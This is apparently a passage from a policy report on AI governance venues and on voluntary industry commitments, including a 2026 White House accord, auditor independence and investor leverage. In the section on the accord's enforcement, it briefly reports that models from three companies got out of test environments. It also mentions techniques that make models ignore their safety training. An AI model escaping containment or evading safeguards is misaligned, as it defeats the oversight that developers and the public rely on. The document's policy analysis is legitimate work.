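The UN held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Unlike the summits, the Dialogue is open to every country by right, including those that will import AI and have no company of their own to regulate.

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* invites contributions from governments, academia, the private sector, the technical community and civil society. Investors have to take part as members of the private sector, the same category as the companies they finance. The six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most others put safety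 first. A meeting of governments alone would therefore probably choose a different agenda from a mixed one.

Governments also disagreed with one another. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked international human rights law in their statements, but the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, governments agree more on access to AI, and the Dialogue could produce real commitments there.

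The Dialogue does not negotiate agreements, and no binding decision has come from it. Summaries of the Geneva meeting and a second in New York in May 2027 will feed into a review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. That review should take place between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then start work on a treaty or close the Dialogue. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, sees this path to a formal decision as an advantage over the summits. But it is slow for anyone who shares Amodei's worry about what AI agents might do within six to twelve months.

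American support is also doubtful. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, Axios (2025) reported. The United States still took part in the Geneva meeting, but sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office instead of a minister.

The scientific panel has a narrower job. Its 40 members, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published their first report just before the Dialogue. They found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel is therefore a good place to settle how fast AI agents are improving, but not how fast they should improve.

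The AI for Good Global Commission comes closer to including funders. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped to launch it on 2 July 2026, with about 44 members. They include heads of government as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. But Huang, Jassy and Smith joined as technology executives rather than as investors, and the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who have no internet access. The commission would have to change its focus before it could ask them about their companies' investments.

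### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats from the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led China's delegation, which included officials from the science ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles global AI governance. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is the clearest result to follow the talks, though military officials had other reasons to want it.

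In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel is the dialogue's most concrete result so far. It could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and the first country needed to explain quickly that no person had ordered it.

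Unofficial talks can help prepare for official ones. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has long run a dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing on AI and national security, which Brookings (2026) describes as "sustained by mutual interest, not mutual trust". Experts can test an idea there before their governments take a position on it. They cannot commit their governments to anything, and neither can companies or investors in either country.

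China is also setting up its own host institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to create it in July 2026. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) presents it as a platform for poorer countries that Western institutions have neglected. But participants in the Brookings-hosted discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and some thought the launch was more about optics than clear commitments.

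### Why ICANN can decide and the IGF cannot

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) grew out of a 2005 UN summit where governments disagreed about American control of the internet. They created a forum where anyone could discuss the problem but gave it no power of oversight. The UN secretary-general appoints the advisory group that plans each annual meeting. Governments hosted 19 of the first 20 meetings, and the other took place online because of the pandemic, according to the forum's *IGF 2025 Summary Report* (2025).

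Even a forum without power can attract political pressure. At the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Egypt in 2009, UN staff removed a poster for a book about online censorship because it mentioned China's internet firewall. The IGF's most visible result is probably that people in more than a hundred countries and regions have set up their own forums on the same model. The UN made the IGF permanent in December 2025.

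ICANN is a nonprofit company in California. Since 1998 it has coordinated the master list of internet domains, such as .com and .org. Computers all over the world rely on this list, so a company that wants to run one of these domains needs ICANN's approval to appear on it. ICANN can therefore set conditions by contract and enforce them without a treaty or a new law.

ICANN used this power against an investor in April 2020. The private equity firm Ethos Capital had agreed to pay $1.135 billion for the organisation that runs .org, which many charities use. Charities feared higher prices and pressure to take down their sites. Critics could complain about the sale at the IGF, which had no power to stop it. But the .org contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, and ICANN's board refused shortly after California's attorney general urged it to.

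ICANN has its own conflict of interest because it is funded by fees from domain names and gains when companies sell more of them. In its 2012 expansion, it received 1,930 applications for new domains at $185,000 each, or about $357 million. An AI body that charged for every model it approved would have a similar incentive to approve more.

The host institution would also need to have something that AI companies cannot do without. Görgen describes three bodies that the heads of AI companies proposed in June and July 2026.

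- Amodei proposed a regulator like the one that certifies aircraft. It could block a model that failed mandatory outside tests.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an industry-funded body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would give it their models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
- Sam Altman preferred an American-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries would have to accept its standards to get access to the technology.

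Görgen, who advises the Brazilian government, objects that the companies are designing their own supervisors. But all three proposals would do more than host discussion, since they rely on control over releases or access. Funders control the companies' chips and money, which are equally important. Suppliers who jointly refused to serve a reckless company would have power much like ICANN's, but they might break antitrust law unless the government authorised the refusal.

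### Industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which its members share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying new capabilities in their models. A company that discovers a way to make models ignore their safety training can quickly warn its rivals, before attackers find it. But outsiders cannot check how much the companies tell one another.

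The forum also manages a research fund that started with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. One of the donors, Jaan Tallinn, had led Anthropic's first large funding round. The forum gives investors no role in decisions about its members' conduct.

The Partnership on AI has a broader membership. Several technology companies founded it in 2016, and nonprofits, universities and media organisations joined later. In 2023 it published guidelines on labelling and using AI-generated media, with ten initial supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC. The digital rights group Access Now had left in 2020, saying that it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes. Both outcomes could be typical, because companies will adopt shared advice that costs them little, but nonprofits have no vote that could force them to give up revenue.

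### Legislatures and the Office of Technology Assessment

A legislature can pass laws and compel testimony, and its hearings are usually public, though Schumer's AI Insight Forums were not. One of the clearest results came in 2025, when California's legislature passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. Tanner and colleagues note that the law's rules for reporting accidents cover four categories of risk and draw on an expert report the state had commissioned. California has since coordinated its definition of an AI incident with New York.

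Congress has also questioned funders about their influence over the companies they finance. In 1912 a House subcommittee summoned the banker J. P. Morgan and asked him how a few banks had gained so much influence. The subcommittee found that partners and directors of a handful of New York institutions sat on the boards of many large corporations. In 1914 Congress restricted directors from serving on the boards of competing companies. A committee could ask Google similar questions about Anthropic, and could demand the contracts as well as testimony.

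Legislators need technical help to ask good questions. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members depended on the administration and industry for facts about new technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. Committees requested its studies, and for each one the staff assembled an outside panel that usually included company experts and their critics. The staff listened to the panel but wrote the report themselves, and set out options for Congress instead of recommending one. The OTA published about 750 reports.

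The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could resist pressure from powerful institutions. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, which found that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Defense Department, which was planning such a defence, wanted the paper withdrawn. The OTA asked outside experts to review the paper and kept it in print.

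Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut the legislature's own costs. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed in September 1995. Some Republicans considered it biased towards Democrats. Many of its studies had taken a year or two, too long for members who had to vote sooner. It had also worked mostly for committee leaders, so other members had little reason to defend it.

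The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, or nearly $50 million in today's money. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. A new OTA would last longer if it answered short questions within weeks, served junior members of both parties and had funding for several years at a time.

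### Investors who question companies together

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social goals, began coordinating a campaign in 2022 in which investors asked technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. The campaign's most traceable result is that some companies published principles after it began. But others were doing so without pressure, and principles take little effort to write, so the investors' effect was probably modest.

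Shareholders can also put a resolution to a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI, and 37.5% of the votes were in favour. That is enough to worry a board that shareholders can replace. The same result at Meta would matter less because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

American disclosure rules make large investors cautious about acting together, because investors who agree on a common plan can count as a single owner. In February 2025 regulators also warned that an investor with more than 5% of a company might have to disclose more if it pressed managers by threatening to vote against directors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

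These groups mostly represent owners of listed shares. Venture funds and cloud suppliers can usually speak to an AI company's executives directly, so they have little reason to sign a joint letter. Public questions therefore often come from the investors with the least private influence over the company.

### The Global Network Initiative

In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his email account. The following year, members of Congress questioned Yahoo, Google and Microsoft about their work in China. The three companies negotiated with human rights groups, academics and investors for two years and launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2008. Members commit to principles on how to respond when a government demands censorship or a user's data. GNI had more than 100 members by April 2024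 (Global Network Initiative, 2024). Amnesty International took part in the negotiations but refused to join because it thought the principles were too weak.

The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* gives six of the 13 board seats to companies, six to other groups and one to an independent chair. Ordinary matters, such as the budget, need a simple majority. All members have equal power in these votes, so the investor has one thirteenth of the total voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

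Major decisions need the votes of two-thirds of the board (nine members) and at least half of each group. These decisions include changing the principles, judging whether a company has complied with them, expelling a member and changing what companies pay. Investors have only one seat, so their representative can block any major decision alone. Under the same rule, companies can block one only if four of their six representatives vote against it. Measured by counting all the winning combinations of votes, the investor has about 16% of the voting power on major decisions and each company has about 6%.

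This veto gives the investor far more power than a single seat suggests. The investor can stop the board from approving a company's conduct, but cannot make the board condemn it. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used the veto, because GNI keeps its sensitive discussions confidential and publishes only summaries that do not attribute remarks.

Federated Hermes, an asset manager, holds the investor seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). GNI's *Board of Directors* lists the bank BNP Paribas and the Church of Sweden as alternates. None of the three is a venture fund or a chip supplier. Google and Microsoft, which supply AI companies with money and computing power, sit on the company side. Investors must endorse GNI's principles to join, so the seat is unlikely to go to one that doesn't consider human rights its concern.

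#### How GNI assesses a company

The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* and the charter describe the process.

1. The company reports on itself after its first year. It then undergoes an independent assessment every two or three years.
2. It chooses an assessor that GNI has accredited and negotiates the fee. People on the assessment team may not take a job with the company for the next 12 months.
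3. The assessor examines the company's policies and a set of real cases, such as its response to a government's demand for a user's messages.
4. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before GNI's accountability committee and board see the report.
5. The board decides whether the company is trying in good faith to follow the principles and getting better at it. If not, it can require corrections, place the company under special review or expel it.

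The Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that its board had found all five companies assessed in 2015/16 compliant, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* reports that eleven companies passed in that round. If each of those 16 assessments had carried a 10% chance of failure, all would still have passed about 19% of the time. With a 20% chance, that falls to 3%. The true failure rate is therefore probably low, either because the companies behaved well or because good faith is an easy standard to meet. The public cannot tell which, because GNI's public reports combine the cases and omit most companies' names.

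#### Where GNI has fallen short

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies had been giving the agency users' data under secret orders. The law forbade the companies from discussing these orders, even with GNI's assessors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned from GNI that October because it could no longer vouch for an assessment process that companies could not tell about the orders. In 2016 New York University's centre for business and human rights also left, objecting to GNI's reliance on company money and lack of clear standards.

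Google gave critics another example in 2018, when journalists, rather than GNI, revealed that the company had been secretly developing a censored search engine for China. GNI was founded to deal with exactly this sort of decision. Google dropped the project after protests by its staff and others.

The process is also slow. GNI planned to assess six companies in the first half of 2025 and report the outcomes in its annual reports, according to its *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*. It released the 2025 report on 4 November 2026, according to its announcement, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). On that schedule, the public waited at least 16 months after an assessment to learn the outcome, and an AI company might have released several new models in that time. The companies due for assessment in 2024 and 2025 included Google, Meta and Microsoft but not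 OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

#### Four open letters

GNI has begun to look at AI more broadly. In November 2026 its executive director, Jason Pielemeier, compared four recent open letters on AI governance. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, covers:

- *Pacing the Frontier*, from July, in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help buy time to deal with the risks
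- *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, from September, by a network of independent testing organisations, with more than 200 signatures
- *Trust Needs Evidence*, from October, by researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, with 141 signatures
- *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, also from October, with 84 signatures, mostly from academics, civil society groups and technical experts in developing countries

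All four letters responded to the pace of AI and supported independent oversight, and three included calls for shared standards. But the letters had different priorities, and few people signed more than one. Pielemeier concludes that the field badly lacks coordination.

Pielemeier's organisation is not neutral, because it co-leads the project that issued the human rights letter and would benefit if people wanted a coordinator. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also give money to Brookings. Still, these interests don't easily explain why the letters share so few signatories. Company employees, testers and human rights groups reached similar conclusions about oversight without working together. Pielemeier does not list investors among the signatories of any of the letters, though oversight would affect what they own.

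### Matching the host to the question

A dangerous flaw that affects several companies' models should go first to the Frontier Model Forum, which can warn the companies within hours, and to the government testing institutes, which have no product to protect. The UN's scientific panel is better for disputed facts that governments need to agree on. Poorer countries' access to AI should be discussed at the UN Dialogue, where those countries have seats. Washington and Beijing need to use their direct channel for an AI incident that might look like a military attack.

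A binding limit on the pace of development needs a legislature, at least until governments agree on a treaty. Companies can explain the costs, but a legislature with something like the Office of Technology Assessment could check their claims independently. The Global Network Initiative's method suits the narrower question of whether a company has kept a promise, provided that someone other than the company chooses and pays the assessor.

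None of these hosts regularly asks funders what they would do if a company slowed down. When a funder attends, it is usually as a developer or supplier, so nobody asks about its stake. The argument that investors will never accept a delay is therefore largely untested.

A congressional committee could start to fill the gap by calling several kinds of funder to one hearing and asking each about the same six-month delay. A standing body would need more careful design. If it copied GNI's rules and had a single investor seat, a cloud company holding that seat could veto every major decision. It would be safer to give shareholders, suppliers and sovereign funds separate seats, with no veto over risks that fall mainly on other people. Google and Microsoft, which both build AI and finance it, should have to choose whether to sit as developers or as funders.

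## Turning discussion into commitments and checking them

Companies can end a discussion with a promise that sounds firm but requires almost nothing of them. The most prominent promise of 2026 was the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It is a voluntary commitment, meaning a published promise that no law enforces. President Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), and it is also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

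### From a state dinner to an accord

The idea came from a private conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported the dinner's connection to the pledge. After the dinner, Zuckerberg talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to the other executives. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Huang gathered support for the draft, and he and administration officials helped to shape the text.

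The executives agreed to the accord over a White House lunch with 31 guests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*). Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Johnson attended for the government (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'*). Trump signed the accord with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

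Zuckerberg had opposed an industry-wide slowdown earlier that month, and the accord contains no limit on pace. Trump and Johnson also opposed a limit, so the text would probably have lacked one whoever wrote it. Zuckerberg more likely influenced the accord's form. It makes each company responsible for its own technology and leaves agreements between companies for later. Amodei, who wanted such agreements, signed it and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

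### The four steps

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys the most capable models should:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
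2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make the same check.
4. Set up an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

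Several layers of checking help only if each can catch faults that the others miss. Suppose the internal team and the outside auditor each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of serious faults get past both. If the auditor sees only the data the team hands over, it may miss the same 20% as the team. The board committee gets its information from both, so it cannot catch what they both miss. Meta has a further difficulty because the directors on an "independent" committee owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes.

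NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to. In August they had agreed at the White House to another voluntary framework, which the government kept private. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about that.

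### What "morally binding" means

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no regulatory requirements. Johnson called it "a statement of principles". Trump expected fear of failure and pressure from rivals, rather than penalties, to make companies comply, and predicted that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

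Rivals have a motive to expose one another but lack the information to do it. Google, for example, cannot see inside Anthropic's tests, and the accord gives it no right to inspect them. A company that accuses a rival also invites questions about its own record, and three of the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had already disclosed that their models got out of test environments.

Older laws can still give a public promise some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, including by breaking its own published promises. Facebook (now Meta) accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking promises about privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety checks. Both kinds of case require showing that a statement was false,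 which is much easier with "we will hire an auditor by 31 December" than with "robust internal controls". Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording.

When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Duball noted the omission in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Five days later Trump put the FTC's chairman on the group that would oversee the government's AI work.

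### What had happened by December

Trump promised to name an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, so he knows how company audits work. He has also argued against a pause in AI development. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vance and Bessent as members. All six are government officials. It is unclear whether Trump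 meant the force to be the committee of ten.

In mid-October the force told the companies to report incidents and began work on a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would end around mid-February 2027.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the force that oversees it met all six signatories. Each company now has until 31 December to set up its internal team and hire an external auditor. There is no penalty for missing that date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January. Ten weeks after the signing, the first of these deadlines had not yet arrived.

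### Testing the text

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, sets a standard for promises like these. Under it, each promise needs a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. The paper also calls for a consequence, because naming an owner serves no practical purpose if the record can't change anything.

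| Test | Text of 29 September | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Six executives signed, but the duties fall on teams and committees | Clayton oversees the accord for the government |
| Date | None | 31 December for teams and auditors, January for standards and board reviews |
| Measurable number | None | None announced |
| Consequence | None | None for missing a date |

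The signatures partly meet the first test, since a journalist can ask Pichai in a year what Google did. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want to identify the person who made a particular decision, rather than a committee or a job title. At OpenAI, for example, Brockman signed for the company, but Sam Altman or his delegate makes the release decisions.

The accord does not mention a tested way to stop a model. The day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is better evidence that the company can stop itself than a signature on an accord. The halt doesn't show whether anyone outside OpenAI could have stopped the model if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

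A promise needs only a few details to pass all the tests. For example, a company could promise that by 31 January its named head of security will demonstrate to the outside auditor that she can shut down every running AI agent within 15 minutes. The auditor would publish how long it took, and if it took longer, the company would start no new agents until it could meet the limit. A company could write this promise in an afternoon, but it might fail in public, so an organiser who hears "robust controls" should ask for a promise like this before the meeting ends.

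If the public judges companies by how many releases they stop, companies may stop a few trivial ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative count is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before a stop was necessary.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord does not specify who may audit a company or what would make an auditor independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. Another auditor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and reports that list what the auditor did not examine. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from such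 rules, but her examples resemble past failures in accounting.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required independent directors to hire the auditors, and created a public body to inspect their work. Accountants had already spent decades writing their own rules on independence. AI auditors have far fewer rules to build on, and an AI company that dislikes an auditor's findings can hire a different one the next year.

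An AI auditor also needs more access than a financial auditor, because bank statements come from a third party, while nearly all the evidence about a model is on its developer's own computers. Amodei and Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The accord doesn't specify that level of access, so its terms are weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered.

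### How earlier promises fared

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), and reporting what models can and cannot do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each promise into specific actions, searched for public evidence that each company had taken them, and gave the company a percentage score. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54% (17 × 16 ÷ 5), so they disclosed only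 about half of what the researchers looked for.

These scores measure what companies disclose better than what they do. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 companies mainly build products on other companies' models, so some promises applied to them less than others. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, and they would have tested their models to some extent anyway. It does show that, two years later, nearly half of what the companies had promised could not be confirmed by outsiders.

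The next commitments came at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit the following February. Each company would define an intolerable level of risk in its framework, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. METR, the independent evaluator, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. xAI published only a draft in time for Paris, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

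The deadline showed which companies were late and probably led some to write a policy sooner, but it had less effect on what they wrote. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was honest about the pressure it faced, but the change makes its promise depend on what its least careful competitor does.

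Even a commitment with a number in it is of little use if nobody can check it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received anything close to that and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. By then the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it. If an outsider had been able to read the computing records every quarter, the shortfall would have become known while the team still existed and could have used the computing power.

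### What funders can bind

Funders can write a promise into a contract that a court can enforce. An investor that pays in stages could make the next payment depend on an independent audit, much as Google ties part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue. Similarly, banks that adopt the Equator Principles have committed since 2003 to write environmental conditions into loans for large projects. A borrower that breaks these conditions can be in default.

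Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. The clause protected Microsoft's commercial rights rather than the public, but it shows that an AI company will accept outside judgment on a technical question when a funder insists.

Withholding a payment deters a company less than the size of the payment suggests. Suppose an investor withholds $10 billion for six months because a company failed its audit. If the company can borrow the same sum at 9% a year, the delay costs it only $450 million in interest. The condition works better if several funders adopt it, or if a supplier imposes it on something harder to replace, such as chips. A funder can also waive the condition whenever enforcing it would cost money, so the contract should let someone else, such as the auditor,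 trigger the withholding.

A funder with a board seat can ask for the committee that the accord describes, but it cannot simply give its director orders, because directors owe their duties to the company. American courts have given some legal force to board oversight. In 2015 three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. Once an AI company's board has a safety committee that receives auditors' reports, the directors will find it harder to claim that they were not told about safety problems.

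Large funds can also put the same questions to every company they own. Norway's sovereign fund holds shares in more than 8,000 companies, both AI developers and the businesses that use their products. Rosenbacke and colleagues worded their three questions so that anyone could put them unchanged to a laboratory, a fund or a ministry:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
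- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A fund can question companies with little effort, though asking commits no one to anything. Comparing the replies is useful because an evasive one is easy to spot next to fifty clear ones. The fund can then vote against the directors of companies that refuse to answer, if its votes have any influence there.

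### Shareholder resolutions and founders' votes

Resolutions are shareholders' most public tool, although in the United States most only advise the board. Reported results at founder-controlled companies can badly understate other shareholders' support. The investment firm Arjuna Capital put much the same resolution to three companies in 2023 and 2024, asking each to report on the risk that its AI would spread misinformation.

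| Company and meeting | Reported support | Founders' share of votes | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | 21% | Negligible | 21% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), June 2024 | 18% | About 51% | About 37% |
| Meta, May 2024 | 17% | About 61% | About 44% |

The last column divides the reported support by the share of votes that the founders do not hold, assuming that the founders voted no and that everybody voted. Some shareholders never vote, which raises the founders' share of the votes cast. If only 80% of the votes not held by Zuckerberg were cast at Meta, about 50% of those cast supported the resolution. The resolution was probably more than twice as popular among Meta shareholders other than Zuckerberg as among Microsoft shareholders, although its reported support was slightly lower at Meta.

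At Anthropic, a resolution that the founders oppose cannot get more than 49.9% of the vote. Shareholders who buy in the November listing may also be unable to propose one until late 2027, because thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020 require someone with $25,000 of shares to hold them for a year first.

A losing vote can still matter, because executives may not want to dismiss the opinion of half their outside investors. But a resolution at these companies works as publicity, so an organiser should not accept "shareholders can raise it at the annual meeting" as a means of enforcement.

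### The venture investors' pledge of 2023

Venture investors reach companies earlier, when founders need them more. In November 2023 the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published commitments on responsible AI with support from the US Commerce Department. At least 35 venture firms signed them, including General Catalyst and Felicis. The firms agreed to encourage the start-ups they funded to win support for responsible AI across the organisation, be open about how their systems work, forecast risks and benefits, test their products for safety, and keep improving.

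Some founders and investors attacked the pledge online, saying it would burden small companies and help large ones. The reaction was out of proportion, since the pledge asked signatories only to make reasonable efforts and set no penalty. It also required no public reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether any start-up lost an investment or changed a product because of it. General Catalyst later invested in Mistral and Anthropic. The pledge may have affected what the firm asked them, but by the tests above it lacked a named person, a date for results, a number and a consequence.

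The backlash does reveal a problem for any funder that acts alone. If two investors offer a founder the same price and only one asks for safety tests, that investor may lose the deal. A common standard would remove this disadvantage if most leading firms adopted it. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest, was not among the signatories.

### The New York bankers' clearing house

Self-policing has worked better in industries where exclusion would have badly hurt a member's business. In 1853 New York's banks set up a clearing house so that their clerks could settle the day's cheques in one room instead of carrying gold around the city. Each bank paid or received only the difference between what it owed the others and what they owed it.

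A bank that could not pay was exposed the same day. The clearing house's members also in effect had to give one another credit overnight, so they started to care how their rivals did business. In 1858 they agreed to keep coin worth at least 20% of their deposits. In a panic, the clearing house examined banks in trouble and issued certificates that members could use in place of cash. In October 1907 it refused to support the Mercantile National Bank until the speculators who controlled it had given up their positions.

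The weakness was the trust companies, which did much the same business as banks and had used the clearing house through its members. When the clearing house told them in 1903 to hold larger reserves, most of them left. One was the Knickerbocker Trust. On 21 October 1907 the bank that cleared its cheques announced that it would stop, and the next day depositors emptied the trust. The panic spread to other trusts and then threatened the careful banks too.

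Rosenbacke and colleagues cite banking as a field where supervision began by agreement and later became binding. Congress set reserve requirements for national banks in the 1860s, and in 1913 it created the Federal Reserve, which took over emergency lending from the clearing house. The bankers had shown legislators which rules were workable, but laws were needed to bind the companies that preferred to stay outside the agreement.

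### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The institute sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant for a week or two, then grades it. At a yearly meeting, it tells the assembled chief executives how every plant did.

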